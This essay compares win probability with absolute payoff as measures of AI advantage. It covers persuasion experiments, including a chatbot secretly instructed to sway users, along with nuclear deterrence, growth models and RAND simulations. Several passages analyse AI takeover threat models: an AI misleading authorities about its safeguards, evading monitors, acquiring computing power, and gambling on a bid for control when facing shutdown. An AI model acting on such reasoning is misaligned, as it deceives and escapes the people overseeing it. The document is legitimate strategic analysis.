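AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it can write. It sent an average of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to send 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to roughly the debaters' speed and message length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones.

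This partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since AI was no more persuasive than the best people when it could write no more than they did. But slow typing is the sort of human limitation that a machine can overcome, and nobody using AI to persuade people would have to slow it down. The experiments do not directly test the prediction about self-interest, because changing one's mind about a policy requires no sacrifice and donors may be glad to give. But they undermine Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for it, which is that trained people are already close to the limit of persuasiveness.

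### What persuasion achieves in ordinary use

Winning a conversation achieves little if the conversation rarely takes place. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes an experiment in which 3,160 American voters used a chatbot built by the researchers for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Other users had an ordinary chatbot for all eight weeks, and some of them then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

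| | Change in opinion | Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment |
|---|---|---|
| **Eight weeks of covert persuasion** | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| **One openly persuasive conversation** | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

Part of the difference is that basic income seldom came up. The chatbot raised it in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was supposed to persuade never encountered the topic. Velez and colleagues chose the topic because it is relevant to everyday conversations about jobs and money, and they added news stories and suggested questions about the economy to create more openings for it.

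But rarity explains only a small part of the tenfold gap. The secret instruction raised the share of users who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points, and the estimated effect on those users was 0.068 standard deviations. If the argument had moved them as much as the open conversation did, the overall effect would have been about 0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18 standard deviations. Rarity therefore halved the effect, and the weakness of the messages reduced it by another factor of about five. The chatbot wrote a median of 54 words about basic income in each covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Some of the effect had probably also faded before the final survey.

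A company could tell its chatbot to argue harder or more often, but users might notice. Even with this restrained approach, users were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. Losing customers would reduce the company's payoff.

A gain of one percentage point in votes can change the win probability a lot or hardly at all, depending on how close the election is. If polls put support for a ballot proposal at 49.5%, with a typical error of two points, it has about a 40% chance of passing, and one more point of support raises that to about 60%. If polls put support at 40%, the same extra point leaves the chance close to zero. The one-point estimate is also uncertain, since the data are consistent with anything from a fall of 1.6 points to a rise of 3.7.

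The choice of rival also matters here. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 participants, in which leading AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But these advertisements have small effects, about the same size as the covert chatbot's, so beating them is much easier than beating a champion debater.

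The AI Futures Project can therefore cite AI's lead over expert persuaders without contradicting Narayanan and Kapoor, who can cite how little the covert chatbot achieved. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's impact depends on power, the ability to change one's environment, and by that standard absolute payoff matters more than win probability. But the covert experiment tested only one topic and one cautious set of instructions. A system that people willingly talked to about politics could achieve much more.

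### Three questions that explain the gap

The expected payoff from repeated contests depends on the stake and the number of contests as well as the win probability. When the two measures disagree, we can therefore ask how large the stake is, how often the contest recurs, and whether the rival improves too, since an equal improvement by the rival usually brings the win probability back towards its original value.

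| Case | How large is the stake? | How often does it recur? | Does the rival improve too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading races | About £2 | About once a minute in each large share | Yes, the leading firms all invest in speed |
| Top chief executives | A tiny fraction of a very large company | Rarely, since few such jobs come up | Yes, rival companies can hire talented executives too |
| Bargaining models | A few dollars in Anthropic's market, hundreds in Liang and Xu's contracts | With every purchase or sale | Often, since the other side can buy the same model |
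| Covert persuasion | A small shift in opinion | In about 3% of conversations | Unknown, since the experiment had no opposing persuader |

In an election, the answer to the third question could change quickly. A campaign with the only persuasive chatbot might gain a point or more of support. If its opponent reached the same voters with an equally persuasive one, the two effects could largely cancel out. Each campaign might still measure a large effect in its own tests, because those tests would compare voters who had talked to its chatbot with voters who had talked to neither.

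## Choosing a measure for decisive strategic advantage

The loser of a price negotiation, an election or a trading race can usually try again, but if a bid to dominate the world succeeds, the losers might never get another chance. Some writers conclude that only the lead over rivals matters in such a bid, which favors win probability as the measure. Others stress that taking control requires soldiers, factories and computers, which favors absolute payoff.

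### The case for win probability

Katzke and Futerman (2024) write in *The Manhattan Trap*, "Advantage is necessarily relative." If two countries both double the number of missiles they can build, each gains a lot in absolute terms, but neither is closer to dominating the other. But a cyberattack that disabled a rival's army could be decisive without increasing the attacker's own output.

Katzke and Futerman examine the argument that the United States should race to build superintelligence before China does. The argument assumes that the first state to have superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. They set out two conditions for such an advantage. First, the leader's military power would have to increase suddenly. If it rose gradually, other states could build their own systems and keep up, or attack the leader's project before it gave the leader a decisive advantage. Second,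 the leader's increased power would have to overcome nuclear deterrence. Neither condition is about the size of the leader's economy.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a split among experts that also concerns relative gains. Believers in the "dominance doctrine" expect AI to take over AI research, so that even a small lead keeps growing until the leader can easily disable its rivals' defences. Believers in the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to do much of today's human work without letting any one actor prevail over the rest. Both groups can expect an enormous absolute payoff, so we could not tell from a forecast of output alone which group is right.

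### Could a takeover come before an economic boom?

If only the lead over rivals matters, an AI might take control while the economy still looks ordinary. Daniel Kokotajlo argued for this possibility in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), which focuses on when the "point of no return" will come, the time when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Advances in AI would cause both this loss and faster economic growth, but different advances might cause each, and the effects might follow after different delays.

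Price is one reason for a difference. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to do many jobs more cheaply than people can. But Kokotajlo suggests that a single very capable system might become the power behind a political faction even if it cost $1 million a day. That is $365 million a year, or less than a thousandth of one percent of world output.

Another reason is that it takes time to design and test new products, build factories for them, and displace established companies. Wars can be quicker. Kokotajlo notes that Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Governments in a cold war might also keep their best AI off the market, which would strengthen them without raising output much.

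Kokotajlo argues that an AI could pass the point of no return without fighting, just by neutralising its opponents, who in 2020 were a small group of researchers. It would only have to persuade the authorities that its safeguards worked, and many respected people might already be saying that.

Kokotajlo accepts that a takeover could come before an economic boom, during one, or years after one began. One objection is that there are far more ways for AI to be useful than to take over, so at least some extra growth should come first. Kokotajlo replies that a noticeable acceleration might require automating something like 30% of human tasks, and that those tasks could well be enough for a takeover. The 30% is a guess, so the reply shows only that the objection isn't conclusive.

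The point of no return can also come before anyone has a decisive strategic advantage. An AI that had talked officials out of a safety rule would still control no territory and might need years to gain any. Kokotajlo's argument is therefore good evidence that growth could be a late warning, but weaker evidence that anyone could dominate the world without first acquiring a lot of resources.

### The case for absolute payoff

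Paul Christiano expects world output to double over four years before it first doubles in one year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now. He reasons that very powerful AI will arrive some years before incredibly powerful AI and will already have sped up growth. He therefore treats growth as a good indicator of AI's other effects, including large military advantages.

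Economic growth can be a useful indicator of military power without causing it. Christiano and Kokotajlo could agree that AI drives both and still disagree about how closely the two rise together. Growth would be a good warning sign if AI improved at most tasks at the same time and companies could deploy it quickly, but a poor one if AI became excellent at strategy, hacking or weapons design while it was still too expensive or unreliable for ordinary jobs. Kokotajlo suggests that the stock-market value of the leading AI projects would be a better indicator than world output, since investors can react before output changes.

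Output also contributes directly to military power, because it pays for armies and research. Suppose two countries with equal output each spend 3% of it on defence. If AI makes one economy four times as large, the same 3% buys four times as much, and the other country would have to spend 12% to match it. But an absolute gain helps a country dominate a rival only to the extent that the rival doesn't share it.

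Even a huge lead in output may not bring control. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says that the US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and that US conventional forces are far superior. Yet the United States cannot impose its will on Russia on issues that Russia cares about enough, because Russia can threaten to use nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy says that the outcome of such disputes depends less on the balance of power than on a "balance of nerves", meaning which side cares more and will take the greater risk.

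### When do states care about relative gains?

Scholars of international relations have argued over a similar question since the 1980s. Liberals held that states mainly pursue absolute gains, so they can cooperate whenever a deal benefits both sides. Realists held that states often refuse such deals because they fear their partner will gain more.

Suppose countries A and B each have 100 units of wealth, and a trade deal would add 30 to A's and 10 to B's. If B cared only about absolute gains, it would sign. The realist Joseph Grieco proposed scoring the deal as *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*), where *V* is the state's own gain, *W* is its partner's, and *k* is how much the state minds falling behind. B's score is 10 − 20*k*, so B refuses if *k* is more than 0.5.

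*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) explained the same behavior without assuming that states mind falling behind. In Powell's model, states want only to maximise their own absolute gains, but a state that gains more from a deal may be able to use the difference to attack its partner. Relative gains then matter when states can turn them into force, which depends on how much they would lose by fighting.

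Suppose the trade example also includes a possible war. After the deal, A would win such a war 58% of the time, and the winner would take everything the war had not destroyed.

| | War destroys 5% of all wealth | War destroys 20% of all wealth |
|---|---|---|
| **A's wealth if it keeps the peace** | 130 | 130 |
| **A's average wealth if it attacks** | 132 | 111 |
| **B's average wealth if A attacks** | 96 | 81 |

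When war destroys only 5%, A does better by attacking after the deal. B would then average 96 units, so it refuses the deal and keeps its 100. When war destroys 20%, A does better by keeping the peace, so B signs and ends up with 110. B wants the same thing in both cases, but it behaves as realists predict when war destroys little and as liberals predict when war destroys a lot.

B might also be able to buy A off. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, describe war as a failure of bargaining that leaves everyone worse off than some agreement they could have reached without fighting. In the cheap war, B could sign the deal and then pay A three units to keep the peace. A would have 133 and B 107, both more than they would get by fighting. But B has to trust A not to demand more once A has grown stronger.

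A win probability can matter even if nobody fights. What A can demand depends on what would happen in a war, so a state that was certain to win could dictate terms without fighting. Counting only actual battles would miss this kind of domination.

*Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal 1991) showed that concern for relative gains makes cooperation harder between two states but has less effect as the number of states grows. If two of ten countries sign an agreement, both gain on the other eight, which can outweigh the gap that opens between them. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument. Snidal answered with another proof of the same result that did not rely on the disputed assumptions. If Snidal is right, relative gains should matter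 more in a two-way AI race between the United States and China than in a race among many countries.

Liberals often support their view with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. In a typical version, each side loses three units over three rounds if both always cooperate and fifteen if both always cheat. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist's blog post, points out that this reasoning fails if one side can eliminate the other, because there may be no second round. A decisive strategic advantage would create that situation. States could therefore reasonably pursue absolute gains for decades and switch to relative gains once they thought a rival might soon be able to disarm them.

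### What odds does a bid for control need?

An AI with a high win rate in ordinary contests could still fail in a bid for control, which may require winning many different contests in a row. It might have to evade its monitors, obtain money and computers, recruit helpers and defeat several separate defences. If there are ten independent contests and the AI has a 95% chance of winning each, its chance of winning all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To have a 95% chance overall, it would need to win each one about 99.5% of the time.

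The 60% figure assumes the contests are independent. If the same strengths and weaknesses decided all ten, the AI would tend to win or lose them together, and its overall chance could be as high as 95%. If the AI could never lose more than one contest, its chance of winning all ten would be only 50%. Being able to retry each failed contest once, with the same odds, would make an even bigger difference, raising the 60% to about 97.5%.

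Whether a given chance is good enough depends on what the bidder could gain and lose. If *p* is the probability of success, a bid is worth making only if

*p* × victory + (1 − *p*) × defeat > status quo.

The break-even probability is therefore (status quo − defeat) / (victory − defeat). With victory worth 100, the status quo 60 and defeat 0, it is 60/100 = 0.60. If defeat is worth −900, perhaps because it means nuclear retaliation, the break-even probability rises to 960/1,000 = 0.96. The table shows how the result changes when the bidder has less to give up.

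| Value of the status quo | Break-even if defeat is worth 0 | Break-even if defeat is worth −900 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.90 |

An edge that gives a 95% chance of winning each of ten contests would just about break even in the top left case. It would fall far short in the top right case, where a bidder would need about a 99.6% chance of winning each contest.

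We cannot infer from a win probability alone whether anyone would act on it, because the decision also depends on the payoffs from victory, defeat and the status quo. If defeat would be catastrophic, only a near-certain victory justifies a bid, and the value of the status quo makes little difference. Even a poor chance may be enough for an actor that would be no worse off after a failed bid than if it did nothing, as might be true of an AI that expected its developers to shut it down. A government that could lose cities would need much better odds than such an AI.

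In a related argument, Powell (1996) traces the danger of war to a mismatch between what a state has and what it could expect to gain by force. In the example with victory worth 100 and defeat worth 0, a state with a 60% chance of victory and a status quo worth 60 gains nothing by fighting, and any cost of war makes fighting a loss. If new technology suddenly raised its chance to 90%, it could expect 90 from fighting, and its rivals would have to concede up to 30 units to keep the peace.

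### What if waiting is no safer?

The calculation assumes that a side keeps the status quo if it doesn't make a bid. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) argues that this holds in a nuclear standoff but not in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people can.

In Tan's model of a nuclear first strike, the attack succeeds with probability π and is then worth *V*. If it fails, it costs the attacker *D*, and preparing it costs *I* either way. Waiting means survival, which Tan values at zero. The strike pays only if

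*V* > (*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) / π.

With no preparation cost, a 90% chance of success and a *D* of 900, victory would have to be worth more than 100. This matches the 0.90 in the bottom row of the table. Worse retaliation deters by increasing how much victory has to be worth.

In an AGI race, an AI that escaped control would harm both sides, whichever side deployed it. Suppose that the first side to deploy has a 50% chance of keeping control, which gives it 100 and its rival 0, and that losing control gives each side −900. Deploying first then has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 900 = −400, and letting the rival go first has an expected value of 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 × 900 = −450. Both are far worse than a status quo of 60, but going first is better by 50. The difference would still be 50 if the disaster were ten times as bad, because the disaster lowers both expected values equally.

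Fear of disaster can even encourage a race. If one side believes that it has a 60% chance of keeping control and that its rival has only a 50% chance, it would value going first at −300 and waiting at −450. Of the 150-point difference, 90 points come from its belief that the rival is more likely to cause a catastrophe, and this part grows with the size of the catastrophe. Each side could hold the same belief about the other.

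Tan's result depends heavily on assuming that the rival will deploy if the other side waits. If the rival would also hold back, waiting preserves the status quo and racing makes no sense on these numbers. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to race. They therefore propose ways for each side to verify what the other is doing. In their view, the main uncertainty is the rival's intentions, which neither win probability nor absolute payoff measures.

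### Could AI make a disarming strike reliable?

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argue that whether AI can remove this ability matters more than who develops AGI first. If AI can't remove it, the winner of the race could still gain a lot. It could expect to win proxy wars, in which nuclear powers have generally refrained from using nuclear weapons. If the winner were China, the United States might be unable to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. But the winner could not safely invade a nuclear power's territory. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls this kind of superiority "subnuclear dominance". It would bring a high win probability in many wars, and perhaps a large payoff, but not world domination.

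A disarming strike has to succeed almost everywhere at once. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so Winter-Levy considers any meaningful victory ruled out if even one submarine escapes. A country might also win a war in the ordinary sense and still regret it. Katzke and Futerman suggest that the United States might eventually prevail in an all-out war with China but would not risk losing a major city to do so.

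Missile defence could relax this requirement. Suppose a rival has 100 mobile launchers with one missile each, and a strike has an independent 99% chance of destroying each launcher. The chance of destroying them all is only about 37%. If the attacker could also reliably shoot down up to three missiles, its chance of escaping retaliation would rise to about 98%. A small improvement in defence could therefore turn a reckless attack into one that exceeds the 0.96 threshold, although it would help much less against a surviving submarine.

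Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that AI could make such a strike possible by making it affordable. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. Radar satellites might spot the wakes of moving submarines, and laser-equipped satellites might detect even stationary ones in clear weather. Underwater drones could then follow them. The same radar satellites could track mobile launchers. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, which might reduce deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders less reluctant to attack.

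In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the attacker can always outspend the defender. Cutting the interceptor's cost a hundredfold, to $100,000, would reverse the advantage. A tenfold cut would only make it cost the same as the missile.

Even a tenfold fall in costs would be hard to achieve by automating office work alone. Pimpale cites the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of this work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest would have to come from cheaper production and parts. Pimpale gives some reason to expect this, noting that a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can sell for over $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand.

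Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, are more doubtful. In the same 80,000 Hours interview, they point out that defenders can respond to each new method. Submarines can use decoys that play recorded engine noise, and missile trucks can hide under netting. Many of these measures are cheap and need no advanced AI. Missile defence is also very expensive today. By Winter-Levy's figures, a system that might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's, could cost the United States around $3.5 trillion over twenty years.

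These replies are strongest if AI improves slowly enough for defenders to react, and Lalwani accepts that very rapid progress could change the conclusion. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) shows how slow some reactions might be. Work on the US Navy's first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class should serve until late in the century. A navy could add decoys within months, but it could not redesign its submarines in time if a rival's AI made decades of progress in a few years.

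The attacker also cannot rehearse a strike on another country's entire nuclear force. A computer model could produce an estimate such as 97%, and the attacker could check parts of it, for example by tracking submarines in peacetime. But the attacker could not check whether everything would work together in a real strike. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know with certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

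Some leaders might wrongly believe they have a decisive advantage. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that people often overrate a new technology at first and may underrate it later. Suppose a leader believes that a strike has a 97% chance of success when the true figure is 60%. If victory is worth 100 and defeat −900, the leader expects the strike to be worth 70 on average, slightly more than a status quo worth 60, but its true average value is −300. Bad estimates can therefore start a war even when neither side has a decisive advantage.

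Defenders act on estimates too. Goldstein and Salib expect a country that feared losing its deterrent to take dangerous precautions. It might let more people order a launch, build systems that fire automatically unless someone stops them, or threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile large enough to damage the world's climate. These measures would make an attack less attractive by making defeat worse, but they would also make accidental war more likely. An accident could destroy cities even if no rival had planned a strike.

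On present evidence, a reliable disarming strike looks possible only for a state with a large AI lead over a rival that is slow to respond. Nobody has shown it is likely, and the claims on both sides depend on forecasts of sensors and weapons that don't yet exist.

### Which contest should we score?

A win probability for world domination means little unless we specify the opponent. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale equates decisive strategic advantage with the ability to disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at the same time without suffering unacceptable damage. A nuclear-armed state currently has eight nuclear-armed rivals or potential rivals. If it had an independent 95% chance of disarming each, it would disarm all eight only about 66% of the time. It could not safely disarm them one by one, because the first attack would warn the rest.

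An AI trying to take over might face opposition from governments, companies and other AI systems. We should also count any AI tools the human opponents would have. Rivalry between AI systems could help people, but Kokotajlo warns against relying on it, because European empires conquered much of the world while fighting one another.

The score should start from the resources each side would have, which might be a little stolen computing power for an escaped AI and a national budget for a government project. It should also include absolute payoff, because whatever a side gains from its edge before the decisive contest adds to its resources in that contest. But the leader should not count on keeping those resources. Katzke and Futerman note that a rival might bomb data centres and chip factories before a superintelligence project was complete.

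Finally, we have to specify how easily the losers could reverse the result. A country that loses a proxy war can rebuild its army, but one that has lost its nuclear arsenal and its AI industry may not get the chance to rebuild them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare to withstand a rival's lead in AGI by making its own AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter AI-enabled weapons. If such preparations worked, a country that came second in the race could recover. Reversibility also matters to the bidder. A failed attempt to influence an election may go unnoticed and allow the bidder to try again, but a failed nuclear strike probably would not.

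"An AI would beat humanity" specifies none of this. A claim that could be assessed might be that an AI with 1% of the world's computing power and no weapons, facing governments whose own AI is six months behind, has a 30% chance of gaining irreversible control within five years. If the AI had 20% of the computing power, or the governments were three years behind, the 30% would no longer apply.

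## Checking whether wins add up to lasting control

A series of wins does not bring lasting control if the loser recovers after each one. We therefore have to check whether each win makes the next one easier or the loser recovers in between.

Suppose a country beats its rival in a contest every year, and each win adds 10 units to its lead. Its win probability is 100% in every row of this table. The rows differ only in what happens between contests.

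| Between contests | Lead after 10 wins | Lead after 50 wins |
|---|---|---|
| The rival makes up half of the lead | 20 | 20 |
| The lead stays the same | 100 | 500 |
| The lead grows by a tenth | 159 | 11,639 |

When the rival makes up half the lead each year, the country soon stops getting further ahead, because it loses as much between contests as it gains from each win. When the lead grows by a tenth each year, most of it comes from growth on earlier wins. A country that won only the first contest would be 1,067 units ahead 49 years later, more than twice the lead of a country that won all fifty but whose lead stayed the same between contests.

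### How quickly can a lead grow?

If two economies start out equal and their continuous growth rates differ by *g*, the faster-growing one is e^(*gt*) times the size of the other after *t* years. The ratio reaches *R* after ln(*R*) / *g* years. With a difference of 2 percentage points, it takes about 2.30 / 0.02 = 115 years to reach ten to one, since ln(10) is about 2.30.

| Difference in growth rates | Years to reach 10 to 1 | Years to reach 100 to 1 |
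|---|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | 115 | 230 |
| 5 percentage points | 46 | 92 |
| 10 percentage points | 23 | 46 |
| 30 percentage points | 7.7 | 15 |

In 115 years, a country that has fallen behind has time to reform its economy, copy its rival or find new allies. Less than eight years is not enough time to build the US Navy's first Columbia-class submarine, by the Navy's own estimate.

These figures assume that the difference in growth rates lasts. If it starts at 30 points but halves every two years as the rival catches up, the ratio never exceeds 2.4 to 1. If it halves every five years, the ratio stays below about 8.7 to 1. We can therefore infer little about domination from a forecast of very fast growth in one country unless the forecast also covers how long the others would take to match that growth.

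### Could one country outgrow the rest?

In a 2025 analysis for Forethought, Tom Davidson considers whether the leading country in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage through growth alone, without attacking anyone. This could not happen if all countries grew at the same steady rate. For example, the US economy would stay about eight times the size of Britain's if both grew by 3% a year.

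Davidson argues that AGI could change this, because a country could then use its output to build computers and robots that serve as workers. These would produce more output, and growth would speed up as the economy got larger. Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth much.

To illustrate the argument, Davidson uses the formula

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is a country's starting output and *k* is a constant that is the same for every country. At any moment, the growth rate equals *k* times current output, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose the leader starts with 60% of world output and grows at 6% a year, while the rest of the world starts with 40% and grows at 4%.

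| Years from the start | Leader's growth rate | Growth rate of the rest | Leader's share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 4% | 60% |
| 10 | 15% | 7% | 69% |
| 15 | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| 16 | 150% | 11% | 93% |
| 16.5 | 600% | 12% | 98% |

The formula gives the leader infinite output after 16 years and eight months, so it must stop being accurate before then. The leader's eventual share depends on how fast an economy can physically grow. Davidson thinks output would have to double every couple of years for one country to produce nearly everything, and suggests that doubling in weeks may be possible at the limits of technology.

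Trade makes the leader's task harder, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. If the United States kept its present share of about 25% of world output, everyone else could form a bloc with the other 75% and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world. AI might raise the US share that far. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson estimates that a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

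A leader that stopped trading would also lose goods it cannot make. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson replies that if a break in trade cut every country's output to a third, the leader would keep its share of world output and could soon regain what it had lost. If its output doubled every year, recovery would take about 19 months. But the output of a leader without chip-making machines could fall much further than that of a rival that had them, and the leader might no longer have more than half of world output.

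Davidson is most convinced by the objection about diffusion, the spread of technology to other countries. Copying is easier than inventing, and the leader's own companies would help their foreign customers catch up. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn a lot by telling workers in German factories, for example, how to build robots. Germany would then have robots that could build more robots. Davidson thinks the most likely way to prevent this is for the United States and its allies to extend their current controls on chip exports, although a small group that had seized power in a coup might also stop the companies from selling this help abroad.

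A bloc might also hesitate to outgrow everyone else because doing so would set a precedent. If 51 people out of 100 with equal wealth outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could prevent such a split, as could a government if the bloc is a single country.

Davidson considers it unlikely but possible that one company could outgrow the world. The world's productive physical capital is worth about $400 trillion. A company that began with $1 trillion of machinery and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson originally expected machinery to take about a year to double just after AGI arrived. At that rate, the company would need nearly nine years to reach $400 trillion, and it would have to keep its monopoly on the best AI throughout without the government stepping in.

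Davidson deliberately leaves out military intervention, a serious omission for anyone using the analysis to predict domination. In the example above, the rest of the world still produces 31% of world output after ten years. It can see where the trend is heading, so it has a strong reason to attack or sabotage the leader while it still can. Even if the leader's technology eventually overcame nuclear deterrence, the leader would first have to survive the years before then.

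### Do secrets leak fast enough?

The diffusion objection would be weaker if AI sped up invention but not copying. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, imagined progress 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. He argued that leaks would not speed up nearly as much, because spies and defectors would still be people working in human institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. If a rival needs three years to copy an invention and progress is ten times as fast, the leader's advantage is equivalent to a thirty-year lead at the old pace.

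A thirty-year lead would have been enormous in the past. Kokotajlo applied Elo ratings to countries and guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have been about 400 points stronger than the world of 1910, which would give it an expected score of 91%. Nobody achieved such a lead. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology in the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out. Kokotajlo thinks one AI project could keep its secrets better than a whole economy.

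Kokotajlo later found a mistake in the argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. A lead measured in ideas is different from a lead measured in time. If a project has 300 secret ideas and its rivals discover 100 a year, it is three years ahead. If public progress speeds up and the rivals discover 1,000 a year, the same 300 ideas put it less than four months ahead. To stay three years ahead, it would need 3,000 secret ideas.

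A project that made all its own discoveries could avoid this. Kokotajlo compares two such projects to identical cars accelerating up a ramp to a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. If most ideas are public, they act like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the gap in time shrinks. Kokotajlo withdrew the original argument but still holds that a shorter lead is enough when progress is faster. He suggests that a company that starts out doing 30% of the strategically relevant research might get far enough ahead.

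Like the cars on the ramp, the two economies in Davidson's formula stay a fixed time apart. In the example, the rest of the world reaches every level of output exactly eight years and four months after the leader. The leader's share approaches 100% only because its economy eventually grows so much during that interval. If growth then stopped at some physical limit, the others would reach the same limit that much later. This is why Davidson thinks the leader might have to claim resources in space to make its position permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that took most of the rest could stay ahead even after everyone had the same technology.

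Slow leaks therefore help a leader only if its rivals cannot speed up their copying. A rival that relied on human engineers might need months to take apart a new robot and learn to build it, and by then the robot could be obsolete. But a rival that had AI only slightly worse than the leader's, or could rent the leader's AI, could copy much faster. Kokotajlo's point about leaks is much stronger for a country with a monopoly on advanced AI than for one that is merely ahead.

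### RAND's model of a growing lead

In a report for RAND, Tobias Sytsma treats catching up and pulling ahead as competing forces and calculates which is stronger. The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them. The Greek letters in the table represent the strengths of the effects.

| Gap | What widens it | What narrows it |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of AI | Experience gained by using AI widely (*β*) | Copying and catch-up research |
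| Use of AI in the economy | Better AI, which is useful for more tasks (*ρ*) | Imitation, saturated markets and too few chips |
| Chips and data centres | Extra income, which the leader can invest (*μ*) | The follower's own investment |

Sytsma gives the leader an initial advantage for 3 to 24 months, then removes it and calculates whether the gaps close or keep widening. If they keep widening, the leader has what Sytsma calls a decisive economic advantage.

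One way for this to happen is an intelligence explosion, which in the model means that better AI speeds up AI research so much that the quality gap widens by itself. But a lead can also compound when each gap would shrink on its own. Suppose the gaps in quality and use would each close at 20% a year. With plenty of chips, they widen instead if *β* × *ρ* is greater than 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The lead therefore grows if *β* and *ρ* are both 0.3, which gives a product of 0.09, but the follower catches up if both are 0.1, which gives 0.01. When chips are scarce, a similar loop can run through income, because a richer leader can buy more chips, use more AI and become richer still.

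Nobody knows how strong these effects are, so Sytsma ran 4,000 twenty-year simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Sytsma also varied how quickly investment responds to higher productivity.

| Head start | Investment responds | Gap closes | Gap widens but stays below 100 to 1 | Income gap reaches 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Slowly | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 3 months | Quickly | 20% | 34% | 46% |
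| 24 months | Slowly | 20% | 21% | 58% |
| 24 months | Quickly | 22% | 16% | 62% |

To reach 100 to 1 in twenty years from an equal start, the leader has to outgrow the follower by about 26 percentage points a year. It could then spend 10% of its income on chips and data centres, which would be ten times the follower's entire income each year. Leads that were widening but had not reached 100 to 1 averaged only 1.3 to 1 after twenty years, so a lead can meet Sytsma's definition of decisive while still quite small.

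These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not the chances that each outcome will happen. Sytsma drew the rate at which the quality gap feeds on itself evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and any value above zero counts as an intelligence explosion, so about 62% of the simulations assumed one. Roughly 78% of those reached 100 to 1, compared with about 5% of the rest, and they made up 1,942 of the 2,024 simulations that reached that ratio. The upper limit of 0.50 also rests on guesses, including that a quarter of the leader's extra speed in software research would survive copying by rivals.

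Comparing simulations with and without an intelligence explosion is more useful than looking at the overall percentages. According to Sytsma's shorter summary for RAND, the income gap typically took about 10 years to reach 100 to 1 with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one, though the fastest cases took only three years.

Sytsma also tested two responses the follower could make once the leader was five times as rich. The stronger one limited the leader's access to chips and added other measures to slow its research and investment. The most forceful version of this response kept the gap below 100 to 1 in 93% of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of those with one. Responding earlier generally worked better. However, a follower with a fifth of the leader's income might be unable to impose these measures, and Sytsma does not model how it would.

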